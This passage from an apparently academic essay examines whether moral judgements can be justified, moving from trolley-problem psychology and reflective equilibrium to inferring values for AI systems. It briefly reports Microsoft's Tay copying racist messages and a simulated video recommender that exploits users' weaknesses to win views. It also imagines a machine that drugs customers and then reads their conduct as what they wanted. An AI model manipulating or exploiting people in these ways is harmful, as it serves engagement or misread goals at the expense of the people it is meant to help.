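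Berker thinks that several arguments one might draw from this are plainly bad. The fact that emotion produces a verdict does not make the verdict unreliable, unless we have some reason to think that emotions are bad guides to value. We cannot call an emotional response a careless shortcut to the right answer unless we know what the right answer is. And evolution presumably also had something to do with people's willingness to sacrifice one life for five. The best argument, he thinks, is about what the verdict responds to:

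1. The emotional processes behind deontological verdicts respond to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So these verdicts respond to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So people should not trust them, though they may still trust their consequentialist verdicts.

Berker doubts the first step. He cites the philosopher Frances Kamm's case in which a trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant turntable. You can turn the table to move them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Turning it counts as personal harm by the 2001 criteria, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. If people's verdict about the footbridge depends on some subtler feature than physical closeness, that feature may well be morally relevant.

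The last step is also doubtful, because a deontologist could make the same complaint about consequentialist verdicts, saying that these ignore the important fact that the man on the bridge is a separate person and not just one unit in a total.

Berker's main objection is that the argument doesn't need the brain scans. It would be just as plausible if we deleted the word "emotional" from the first step, or supposed that a single part of the brain produces both kinds of verdict. The argument depends only on what the verdicts respond to and whether that is morally relevant, and no scan can settle whether it is morally relevant. Berker imagines discovering that a brain area which is active whenever people make an obvious logical mistake is also active when they judge that killing infants is wrong. Nobody would start killing infants because of this. We would have to examine the reasoning behind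 the judgement to find out whether it rested on the same mistake.

Greene largely agrees about the scans. He says that his argument relies on a psychological theory, which scans support but other evidence could support without them. He also agrees that science alone cannot yield a moral conclusion, but he thinks it can still contribute to one. For example, studies have found that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we need the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant. We also need the studies, because jurors may sincerely believe that race did not influence them.

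For the footbridge, Greene cites experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2009. They asked separate groups of people whether it was acceptable to use the man's body to stop the trolley, and varied only the method:

| How the man gets onto the track | Approved |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
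| You open the trapdoor with a switch some way off | 63% |

Using personal force, meaning the force of one's own muscles, made a large difference to approval, while touching the man or standing near him made little. People who doubted that the plan would work were somewhat less likely to approve, but allowing for these doubts reduced the gap between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about a tenth. Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, repeated these experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force had an effect in every group of cultures they compared.

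This answers part of Berker's objection. Almost everyone, including deontologists, thinks that pushing a man and dropping him through a trapdoor are morally equivalent if he dies either way and for the same purpose. Without the experiment, few would have guessed how differently people judge the two. People already accepted the moral premise, and the research showed that their verdicts do not fit it.

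But the research doesn't show which verdict to give up. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, point out that people may be too sensitive to force when they condemn the push, or not sensitive enough to the killing when they approve of the trapdoor. The second possibility is quite plausible, since people generally think it is a failing in a bomber pilot if he finds it easy to kill people he cannot see. Greene himself asked which verdict was at fault. He also found that people distinguish between using someone's death as a means and causing it as a side effect, a distinction that many philosophers think is morally important. Distrusting the influence of force gives us no reason to reject that distinction.

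Greene relies on the dual-process theory to argue that the verdict against pushing is the mistaken one. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. He compares automatic responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they were designed for. In his view, neither evolution nor experience has prepared people for runaway trolleys or climate change, so they should switch to manual and reason through such problems.

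Dale and Gawronski dispute the link between consequentialist verdicts and reasoning. Suppose two people approve of hitting the switch to save five. One would not hit it to save only one, while the other would hit it regardless of how many it saved. Trolley experiments would count both answers as consequentialist, but the second person is just inclined to act. Gawronski and his colleagues therefore vary whether acting does more good than harm and whether moral norms forbid or require it. This lets them estimate separately how much people's answers depend on consequences, norms and a general preference for doing nothing. In 2017 they reported that a distracting task increased the preference for doing nothing and did not make people care less about consequences. If so, the slower answers in Greene's 2008 study are weaker evidence that consequentialist verdicts come from careful reasoning.

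Even if these judgements did come from careful reasoning, the reasoning would need a moral premise that deliberation does not itself supply, such as that five deaths are worse than one and nothing else matters.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

The order in which someone reads two stories is even less likely to be morally relevant than muscular force. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgements to a similar degree. It also affected whether the philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles related to the scenarios, so a philosopher who cited a principle to defend her verdict might have believed it partly because of the order.

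Before this, philosophers could answer such findings with the expertise defence, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes. Most experiments had tested people with no philosophical training, and their unreliability might not be evidence about trained philosophers. Tobia and colleagues note that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, and that the evidence against it is limited.

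*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested the defence again, with hundreds of academics who had graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group from other fields. The tests used trolley cases and a puzzle in which people choose differently between the same medical programmes depending on whether the description mentions lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were no less susceptible than the others to the order of the cases or their wording. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not help, and those who claimed expertise on the issue did no better.

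To see what such a result can undermine, suppose that 200 philosophers judge both trolley cases. Half of them, chosen at random, read the switch case first, and 80 of these 100 say that it is permissible to hit the switch. The other half read the footbridge case first, and only 65 of them say so. One of the 80 learns about the experiment and reasons as follows:

1. Whether philosophers approve of hitting the switch depends partly on which case they read first. (This premise is empirical, and the random assignment supports it.)
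2. Which case someone reads first has no bearing on whether it is permissible to hit the switch. (This is a moral premise, though hardly anyone would deny it.)
3. If a verdict may depend on something that has no bearing on whether it is true, the person who holds it has some reason to trust it less. (This is a normative premise about belief.)
4. So I have some reason to trust my verdict less.

How much less depends on the size of the effect. Suppose reading the footbridge case first can turn approval into disapproval but never the reverse. Then about 65 in every 100 philosophers would approve in either order, 20 would disapprove in either order, and the other 15 would disapprove only if they read the footbridge case first. She is one of the 80 who approved, so the chance that her verdict depends on the order is 15 in 80, or about 19 per cent. For someone who read the footbridge case first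 and disapproved, the chance is 15 in 35, or about 43 per cent.

If 78 of the second group had approved instead of 65, her chance would be only 2 in 80, and she could reasonably hold her view much as before. But a small difference between groups can hide a large effect on individuals. If the order turned 20 people against hitting the switch and 18 in favour of it, the groups would still differ by only two, but 38 verdicts in 100 would depend on the order. To detect this, researchers would have to test the same people more than once and hope they did not remember their earlier answers.

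She also doesn't know which order misled people. Reading about the footbridge first might horrify them in a way that is irrelevant to the switch case. Or it might help them notice that hitting the switch also kills someone who was in no danger. If so, the philosophers who read the switch case first missed something. She needs to think more about the trolley cases to decide between these explanations.

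The pattern of order effects is awkward for Singer and Greene. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found that the order of the cases changed people's verdicts on acts they would normally accept, such as hitting the switch, but not on acts they would normally reject, such as pushing the man. A critic who distrusts verdicts that are easier to shift should therefore distrust the verdict on hitting the switch, which consequentialists wanted to keep, before the verdict on pushing the man.

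The woman who condemns the tormentor can try similar tests on herself. She can imagine him hurting the stranger by pressing a button in another room, and consider the case after various others. If she condemns him just as firmly each time, she has some evidence that neither muscular force nor the order of cases caused her verdict, though a Space Cannibal's approval might be just as steady.

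## Justifying a starting point by reflection from within

When the woman imagines the tormentor pressing a button instead of using his hands, she is testing one of her judgements against others she holds. It is hard to see what else she could test it against. Knight begins from this limitation in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to justify them by appealing in some way to human judgement.

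Some philosophers think such an appeal can justify a starting point. Upbringing and evolution may have given the woman her horror of cruelty, but she can examine it with the faculties she has and keep it or give it up. If so, the horror is open to question, and it is more than a cause of her beliefs.

### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that people check rules against the inferences they accept, and inferences against the rules. If a rule permits an inference they cannot accept, they amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend, they reject the inference. Goodman admitted this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

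John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it by adjusting her particular judgements and general principles until they support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that fit these judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects, and she may revise any of her judgements. For example, she can take into account evidence that the order of two stories affects people's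 verdicts.

Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, works through a real example. In a 2008 paper, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson changed her mind about whether a bystander may hit the switch. She began with four judgements:

- The driver of a runaway trolley must steer it away from five people, even though it will then kill one.
- A bystander may hit the switch.
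- A bystander must not push the man off the footbridge.
- A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.

She also had two principles. The first is that you must not kill five people if you can kill one instead, which covers the driver, whose trolley will kill five if he does nothing. The second is that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This gives the right result for the judge and the footbridge, but it also forbids the bystander from hitting the switch.

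Thomson could have made her views consistent at once by giving up her judgement about the switch. Rechnitzer thinks this would have been premature, because Thomson held the judgement firmly and the principle might have fitted the other cases by accident. Thomson considered some new cases instead:

1. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. If he is unwilling to die, he must not kill the workman, since he would be making someone else pay for his good deed.
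2. Suppose he has no such option, but would not have taken it anyway. He still has no right to make the workman pay a price that he would not pay himself.
3. Suppose he would gladly have died to save the five. The workman has no duty to be so generous, and the bystander cannot assume that he would agree to die. So this bystander must not hit the switch either.

Every bystander either would or would not have given his life, so Thomson concluded that none of them may hit the switch. Rechnitzer finds this revision defensible, because by this stage several other judgements support the principle. But Rechnitzer also concludes that Thomson did not reach a justified position, and faults her for never exploring the option of giving up the principle instead. Someone surer of their judgement about the switch than of the principle could reason in the opposite direction, and conclude that a bystander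 who would have given his own life may hit it.

### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt complained that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Brun, Betz and Beisbart's *Reflective equilibrium*, 2025). He saw no reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral judgement makes it credible, and a coherent set of beliefs can still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe someone whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required. He may be calm and well informed and have nothing to gain, and so may a Space Cannibal who has thought carefully about killing for fun.

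Defenders reply that few prejudices would survive wide reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to liberty and equality, but has little confidence in these values. If he discarded the judgements he made with hesitation, as Rawls allowed, he would lose the ones most likely to change his mind. If he keeps them, he may find principles that support them and come to doubt the rest of his views. But the method can help him only because he already feels some attraction to better values.

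We could instead exclude judgements such as the one about random killing from the start, but only by using moral standards that the method was supposed to help us find.

Another reply is that some judgements have credibility before anyone fits them together. Rechnitzer makes this one of the conditions for reflective equilibrium, and says that a judgement can have independent credibility because it accommodates an observation, an intuition or someone's testimony, for example. C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher, had shown in 1946 why this matters by comparing a set of beliefs to witnesses who tell the same story. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime, and three witnesses independently name the same man. If they are all guessing, the probability that he did it is still 10 per cent. Now suppose each witness names the right man 30 per cent of the time and otherwise picks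 one of the other nine at random. Then the probability that he did it is:

(0.1 × 0.3³) / (0.1 × 0.3³ + 0.9 × (0.7/9)³) ≈ 0.86

Agreement can therefore turn a little credibility into a lot, but only if the witnesses have some credibility already and are independent. If two of them just repeat the third, the probability is only 30 per cent. The woman learned many of her moral judgements from the same parents, so the agreement among those judgements is weaker evidence than it looks. Brandt will also ask why any of her judgements has even a little credibility to begin with.

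Gilbert Harman holds that every belief is justified by default, and that people may keep their beliefs until they have some special reason to stop. He defends this partly as a way to avoid scepticism, since nobody has managed to prove from a neutral starting point that there is a physical world. Kriegel (2013), in *Justifying Desires*, explores extending this idea to desires, so that each desire gives a person some reason to act and is "innocent until found guilty". Kriegel admits having only limited confidence in the extension. The extension would make the tormentor's desire innocent too, unless something counts against it. The woman thinks the stranger's pain counts against it, but the tormentor may not.

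If reflection brought everyone to the same conclusions, people might worry less about where they started. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community in which each member is certain to reach an equilibrium, and finds that members rarely converge on a small number of equilibria. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) also finds that simulated reflection does not lead to a unique result, but that it does increase agreement. Brun and colleagues report that Freivogel's simulations also show that far fewer positions can be in equilibrium than can serve as starting points. This answers the charge that the method can justify anything, but it leaves open whether the surviving positions are true, since people may agree because they copied the same mistake.

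Thomas Scanlon points out that people can use the method without having to accept every equilibrium as justified. When two people disagree, they can look for where their reasoning diverged. The woman and the Cannibal would find that they had disagreed from the start. Folke Tersman suggests that people should not count a judgement as considered if an equally good judge rejects it. On that rule, if Cannibals are as good at judging moral questions as humans, neither side may start from its view of killing for fun. The Cannibals agree with humans about promises, which is some evidence that they are equally good judges, but most humans would take the Cannibals' enjoyment of killing as evidence that they are not.

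### Using perception to check perception

William Alston, an American epistemologist, examined a similar circle in "Epistemic Circularity" (1986). Suppose a woman wants to show that perception is reliable, and keeps a record:

- On Monday she formed the perceptual belief that the cat was on the mat, and it was on the mat.
- On Tuesday she formed the perceptual belief that it was raining, and it was raining.
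- After many more entries like these, she concludes that perception is reliable.

The conclusion is not one of the premises, so she has not simply assumed it. But she knows that the cat was on the mat only because she saw it there. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because she can be justified in believing the premises only by depending on the reliability she is trying to establish.

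Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and people can be justified in trusting it without first showing that it is, then the woman is justified in believing each entry and can generalise from them. A reliabilist like Goldman should agree. Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne makes this hard to accept. Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time it reads "full", she notes the reading and also notes that the tank is full. After a few weeks she concludes that her gauge is never wrong, but she hasn't found this out, even if the gauge is excellent.

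Alston recognised that a crystal-ball gazer could keep the same sort of record, and that the argument succeeds only if the source really is reliable. So the argument cannot settle the matter for someone who doubts the source's reliability. In later work he gave more weight to what he called significant self-support. People use perception to predict what they and others will see, and these predictions often succeed even though they could have failed. Roxanne could get similar support by checking whether the car stops when the gauge reads "empty".

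A moral track record is more like Roxanne's. The woman can note that she judged the tormentor to be doing wrong and that he was doing wrong. This gives her a perfect record, but a Cannibal can get a perfect record in the same way.

### Yudkowsky's reflective loops

Yudkowsky discusses this kind of circle in the essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He believes the sun will rise tomorrow because he has seen it rise on thousands of days. This raises Hume's problem that any such argument assumes the past is a guide to the future.

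Yudkowsky sees an important difference between two ways of treating such an assumption. Someone may declare that it cannot be justified and refuse to examine it further. Or he may keep examining it with all his intelligence, even though his intelligence depends on it. Yudkowsky asks how well predicting from the past has worked, whether the universe looks like a place where it would work, and how natural selection could have produced a brain that does it. He admits that his answers eventually become circular. But he sees no alternative, because even trusting a computer program instead would be his own decision. And no one can justify a belief to something with no way of reasoning, such as a rock.

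To show that he does not accept every circular argument, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other says that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If this were a good way to support a claim, people could discover the masses of atoms without observing anything. Yudkowsky rejects it because he sees no plausible way the sheet could have come to match the facts about helium. He thinks there is a plausible explanation of how brains came to match the facts, since natural selection would have eliminated creatures that were hopeless at learning from experience.

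He also imagines minds that expect the opposite of what has happened before. The more often the sun has risen, the less they expect it to rise again. When someone asks why they rely on a method that always fails, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their principle, past failure is a reason to expect success, just as past success is for ordinary people, so each method supports its own use.

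Yudkowsky does not give a precise test for telling good loops from bad. He says common sense should be enough, and that someone determined to rely on a bad circle will call it a reflective loop anyway. In a comment on Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), abramdemski largely accepts Yudkowsky's answer but points out that most people won't finish the essay able to tell bad circular arguments from acceptable ones.

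Neither of two possible tests for a good loop excludes minds that expect the opposite of what has happened before. The first, based on Yudkowsky's examples, could require that the examination be able to go against the assumption. The sheet of paper fails this test because it would support any mass for helium equally well. But these minds pass, because if their method had always worked, they would now expect it to fail, and so they could have found evidence against it. The second test asks for a plausible causal story, but these minds have their own idea of what is plausible. They can know that such minds usually die young and still expect to be the exception.

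Rawls's follower Norman Daniels proposed a more limited test, which requires background theories to have some support that does not come from the judgements they are meant to back up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, and supports this with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody chooses freely. If his only ground for denying free choice is his belief that nobody should be very badly off, the theories add no support to that belief. The test is useful for catching theories that only restate a judgement in a different form, but a Cannibal's theories could pass it.

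Some loops are better than others, even though there is no general test. Minds that expect the opposite of what they have experienced will go hungry while they look for food where they have never found any. But no examination is certain to show them this, since every failure may make them more confident.

### Whether the method works for values

Yudkowsky thinks that religious people who lose their faith do so by using abilities they already have. They notice that something their beliefs led them to expect does not happen. For example, God doesn't answer their prayers, or the voice they hear in their hearts cannot tell them the hundredth digit of pi.

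The belief that cruelty is wrong does not predict anything in this way. The closest thing to a failed prediction is disappointment, as when a man spends years pursuing fame, gets it and finds that he does not care for it. But he learns this by comparing how he feels with how he had hoped to feel. A Cannibal who expects killing to be fun can make the same comparison and not be disappointed, because he does find it fun.

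Reflection can still remove contradictions and factual mistakes from a person's values. People may also come to distrust a value because of its cause. Someone who realises that he began to approve of a rule when it started to make him money has a reason to reconsider it. But, as Street pointed out, he has to judge it by his other values, and if those are bad enough, he may correct himself in the wrong direction. For example, a Cannibal who noticed that he sometimes pitied his victims might dismiss his pity as an effect of tiredness.

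Yudkowsky's account of brains is also hard to adapt to values, because that would require a moral premise such as Enoch's. And someone who has taken the pill that makes him want to murder may examine his new values as carefully as he can and approve of them.

Yudkowsky's point that nobody can do better than to use the mind she has does carry over. It would be odd to blame the woman for judging cruelty by her own values when she has no others to judge it by. This helps show that she is not being careless, which matters if a justified belief is one that a careful person could hold. But it doesn't assure her that she is right, and a careful Cannibal can defend himself in the same way.

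### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Christine Korsgaard, the Kantian constructivist, thinks that reflection itself requires certain values, whatever a person starts with. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that humans, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. On her view, a desire gives a person a reason to act only if they endorse acting on it when they reflect. She calls this idea reflective endorsement and finds an early version of it in Hume, who observed that the moral sense approves of itself when it considers its own origins.

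She then argues, roughly, as follows:

1. To act, a person has to treat some consideration as a reason.
2. She decides what counts as a reason by relying on some description under which she values herself, such as being a mother, a friend or a citizen. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. She could give up any one of these, but without any she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs practical identities because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that needs reasons in order to act.
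5. So if she takes her practical identities to give her reasons, she must also value her own humanity.

Unlike Yudkowsky's loops, this argument is supposed to lead everyone to the same value. Street accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, but Korsgaard thinks anyone who values torture is already committed to a value that counts against it. G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could reflect on his code of honour and endorse it. Korsgaard replied that his obligations to the gang are real in a way, but that he would give up this identity if he reflected long enough.

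The step from needing reasons to valuing one's humanity is open to question. A woman with diabetes has reasons to take insulin because she is ill, but she does not have to value her illness. Korsgaard could answer that the illness gives her reasons only because she already values herself. That is a fair answer for insulin, but someone might care about his children or his garden while thinking that he matters very little himself.

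Even if a person has to value his own humanity, he might not have to value a stranger's. Korsgaard considers a case in which one stranger torments another, and the victim asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person had a reason to stop. He would think so because he is a person, and his victim is a person too. Korsgaard adds that reasons are public, much as Wittgenstein argued that meanings are, so the tormentor cannot hear the victim's words as mere noise. But he could understand the victim's reasons without sharing them, just as a chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen but has no reason to help.

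### Why be an agent?

In later work, Korsgaard derives standards for action from what action is. A house, for example, is a kind of shelter, so we can call a house that lets in the rain a bad house without appealing to any further value. Similarly, she argues that the function of action is to make a person into a unified agent, and that people can do this well only if they follow the moral law. The view that norms follow from what it is to be an agent is called constitutivism.

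David Enoch attacked constitutivism in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if being an agent requires certain aims, someone could say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks those aims. If constitutivists say that he ought to be an agent, they need a reason that does not come from agency. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anyone may not be playing chess, but this criticism means little to him unless he has a reason to play. Searle's argument from promising faced much the same objection.

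Constitutivists such as Luca Ferrero reply that people can leave a game of chess but not agency. Anyone who asks why he should be an agent is looking for a reason, and so is already doing what agents do. Even killing himself would be an action. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. People have made the same objection to Strawson's claim that nobody could give up resentment. But a reluctant chess player has other concerns by which to judge the game, whereas nobody can deliberate about agency without being an agent. The reply does show that the shmagent's question is strange. It doesn't follow that the standards of agency are good, since a sceptic can use them to argue that they fail to support themselves.

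Belief seems a more promising case for constitutivism. When a woman considers whether to believe that it is raining, she asks only whether it *is* raining, not whether it would be nice to think so. Some philosophers explain this by saying that the concept of belief includes a norm that a belief is correct only if it is true. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, reject this explanation because it works only if people always try to do what they think is correct, and they don't. If people only usually consider the truth when they deliberate, a tendency to respond to evidence can explain this without a norm. On that account, the essential feature of belief is a causal tendency, which does not by itself determine what anyone ought to believe.

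For agency, the answer also depends on how much constitutivists include in the definition. If every creature that acts for reasons is an agent, then nobody who asks for a reason can avoid being one, but the Cannibals are agents too, since they plan their killings with care. If an agent must also respect other people, the Cannibals are only shmagents, and they can go on killing for fun while still deliberating and keeping their promises.

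## What could justify the values of an artificial agent

People do not choose the desires and feelings they start with. An artificial agent starts with whatever its designers build or train into it, so they have to decide what it should value, or at least how it should find out. Many of them hope an agent can learn what to value by observing people, which will work only if facts about people can show what is worth valuing. Once training has given an agent values, we can ask whether anything justifies them or whether the training only explains them.

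### What a tea-drinker wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for working out people's goals from their behaviour. A program records what someone does and searches for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action she could take in each situation, showing how much she wants it. With the right reward function, a machine could help her get what she wants even where she would have failed on her own.

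The difficulty is that people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, *R*, represents what she wants. Her planner, *p*, turns what she wants into action, and includes her skill as well as her biases and blunders. Together they produce her policy, *π*, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

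*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only what an agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer knew the agent's whole policy, *π*, every reward function would fit it, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces *π* from every reward function.

Suppose a woman makes tea every morning, although there is coffee in the cupboard. At least three explanations fit:

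| Explanation | Her reward function | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the drink with the higher number |
| Creature of habit | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Makes tea whatever the numbers are |
| Perverse tea-hater | Tea –1, coffee 0 | Takes the drink with the lower number |

A helpful machine should bring a tea drinker her tea if she loves it and hide it from her if she hates it. Watching her for another year would not settle which is true, because all three explanations predict that she will drink tea every morning. Asking her would not settle it either, because her policy includes what she says, and someone perverse enough to drink what she hates might also say that she loves it.

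A machine that guesses a person's reward function wrongly could serve that person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, which is how far the machine falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that observation cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

Most people would say that the woman loves tea, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's version of this explanation, she gives the top score to whatever she does. By that account, if she absent-mindedly puts salt in her tea, she wanted salty tea. Williams's man who mistook petrol for gin likewise wanted to drink petrol. A sensible explanation has to count the salt as a mistake, but her behaviour alone does not show which of her actions are mistakes.

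### Why simplicity does not help

The perverse tea-hater looks like the kind of far-fetched hypothesis that scientists avoid by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the woman's behaviour can get her policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy.
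2. Anyone who has a program for her policy can turn it into each of the three explanations by adding a few lines. For the creature of habit, the addition is roughly "ignore the numbers and follow this policy".
3. So all three explanations are nearly as short as an explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy has 10,000 lines, and each of the three explanations has 10,010. An explanation her friends would accept might have 11,000, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, psychologists have found that people will pay more or less for something after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include how much of each offer was due to the irrelevant number.

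Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. The first part of their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol. But they have another argument that does not need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every number in the sensible explanation's reward function, and have the planner treat every number as if its sign were reversed, the new explanation fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. So we cannot tell what a person loves from what she hates by choosing the simpler explanation.

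### What an observer has to assume

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably, which nobody could deduce from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples such as that a red-faced man shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing, or that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes. They think a program needs at least some assumptions like these from its designers, and that a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand.

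Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the step from behaviour to desires, although they call it an instance of the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". "She wants tea" is a descriptive claim, and it takes a further step to get from her desires to what anyone ought to do. An observer may need some idea of rationality to infer desires from behaviour, as Jaegwon Kim argued about the man who says it is raining and hangs out his washing. But someone who has correctly worked out that the tormentor enjoys hurting strangers has not yet learned anything about whether to help him.

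Even if we could look inside people's heads, we would have to interpret what we found there to discover what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player called Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to call, which ends the round. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we knew that the part labelled "Bob's manner" really represented it. Scientists who examined her brain would have to interpret its parts without any labels.

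The same problem arises when someone interferes with a person's behaviour. Suppose Obert takes the pill and commits a murder. One explanation is that he now wants to murder and is good at it. Another is that he wants what he always wanted, but the pill has taken over his planner. Both explanations fit everything he does. A machine that assumed people are rational would accept the first. If it drugged its customers, it might conclude that it had given them what they wanted.

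Later researchers have proposed better assumptions, but have not shown how to do without any. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. Under this assumption, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × the expected utility of *c*), where *β* measures how rational the person is. If tea has utility 2, coffee has utility 0 and *β* is 1, the woman chooses tea with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. If tea has utility –2 and *β* is –1, the probability is the same. Researchers exclude the second possibility by assuming that *β* is never negative, which means that nobody systematically favours options with lower utility.

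Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, the woman makes tea out of habit because thinking about it every morning would not be worth the effort. They suggest that this assumption may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, since it excludes many strange planners. The assumption is also charitable, and they recommend it partly because it treats people as rational. They have therefore chosen the kind of normative assumption that the theorem implies they need.

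Gorman and Armstrong use a simulated video service to show why such assumptions matter. Each video has five features that match or fail to match what a user wants, and five that exploit the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. A system that knew everything about the users and tried only to get its videos watched succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got its videos watched only about 46 per cent of the time, but left users better off. Someone who judged by viewing figures would prefer the first system. Gorman and Armstrong could tell that it was worse because they had decided in advance which features counted as exploiting weaknesses.

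### Copying what people value

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that designers would commit the naturalistic fallacy if they simply had a machine copy what people want and think is right, even if it could discover these values exactly. They use the phrase more broadly than Moore did, for any attempt to derive a normative conclusion from descriptive premises alone. Their example is the argument that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical.

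Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk by imitating people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair did better by learning from pedestrians to keep to the right. But *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that the wheelchair learned good manners because its designers had used their own judgement to choose polite pedestrians for it to copy. On a crowded New York street, it could have become a "demon wheelchair".

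A more ambitious project, the Moral Machine website, collected more than 30 million answers from people about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Another group of researchers used these answers to estimate how much weight people give to saving, say, a young person over an old one. Kim and colleagues accept the estimates as a description of people's opinions. But if designers built the results into cars, the cars would reproduce any prejudice in the answers. The scenarios left out race, which prevented one such prejudice from appearing, but leaving it out was a moral choice that the answers could not have justified.

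In their earlier paper, Kim and colleagues accept that the inference becomes valid if we add the bridge premise that machines ought to have our values. But they call this premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another. In the later paper they reject it as plainly unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have approved of slavery.

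This is a good objection to copying what people do, but "our values" could instead mean the values people would keep after careful reflection. People who cheat usually disapprove of cheating, and a machine that had learned both the habit and the disapproval could use the disapproval to correct the habit. So designers might prefer the premise that machines ought to have our values in this second sense. Tay would not have met that standard. But the premise is still normative, and it makes a machine's values only as good as the results of human reflection, which may depend on the values people start with.

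Kim and colleagues want to begin instead with principles that follow from the logic of acting for reasons. For example, someone considers stealing a watch from a shop because he would like to have it and could get away with it. If these reasons justify the theft for him, they justify it for anyone else who has them. But if everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would install better security and he could not get away with it. He cannot rationally believe that everyone could act on his reasons, so the theft is wrong. On this approach, observing people helps us find out what would happen if everyone stole, but the principle does not come from observation.

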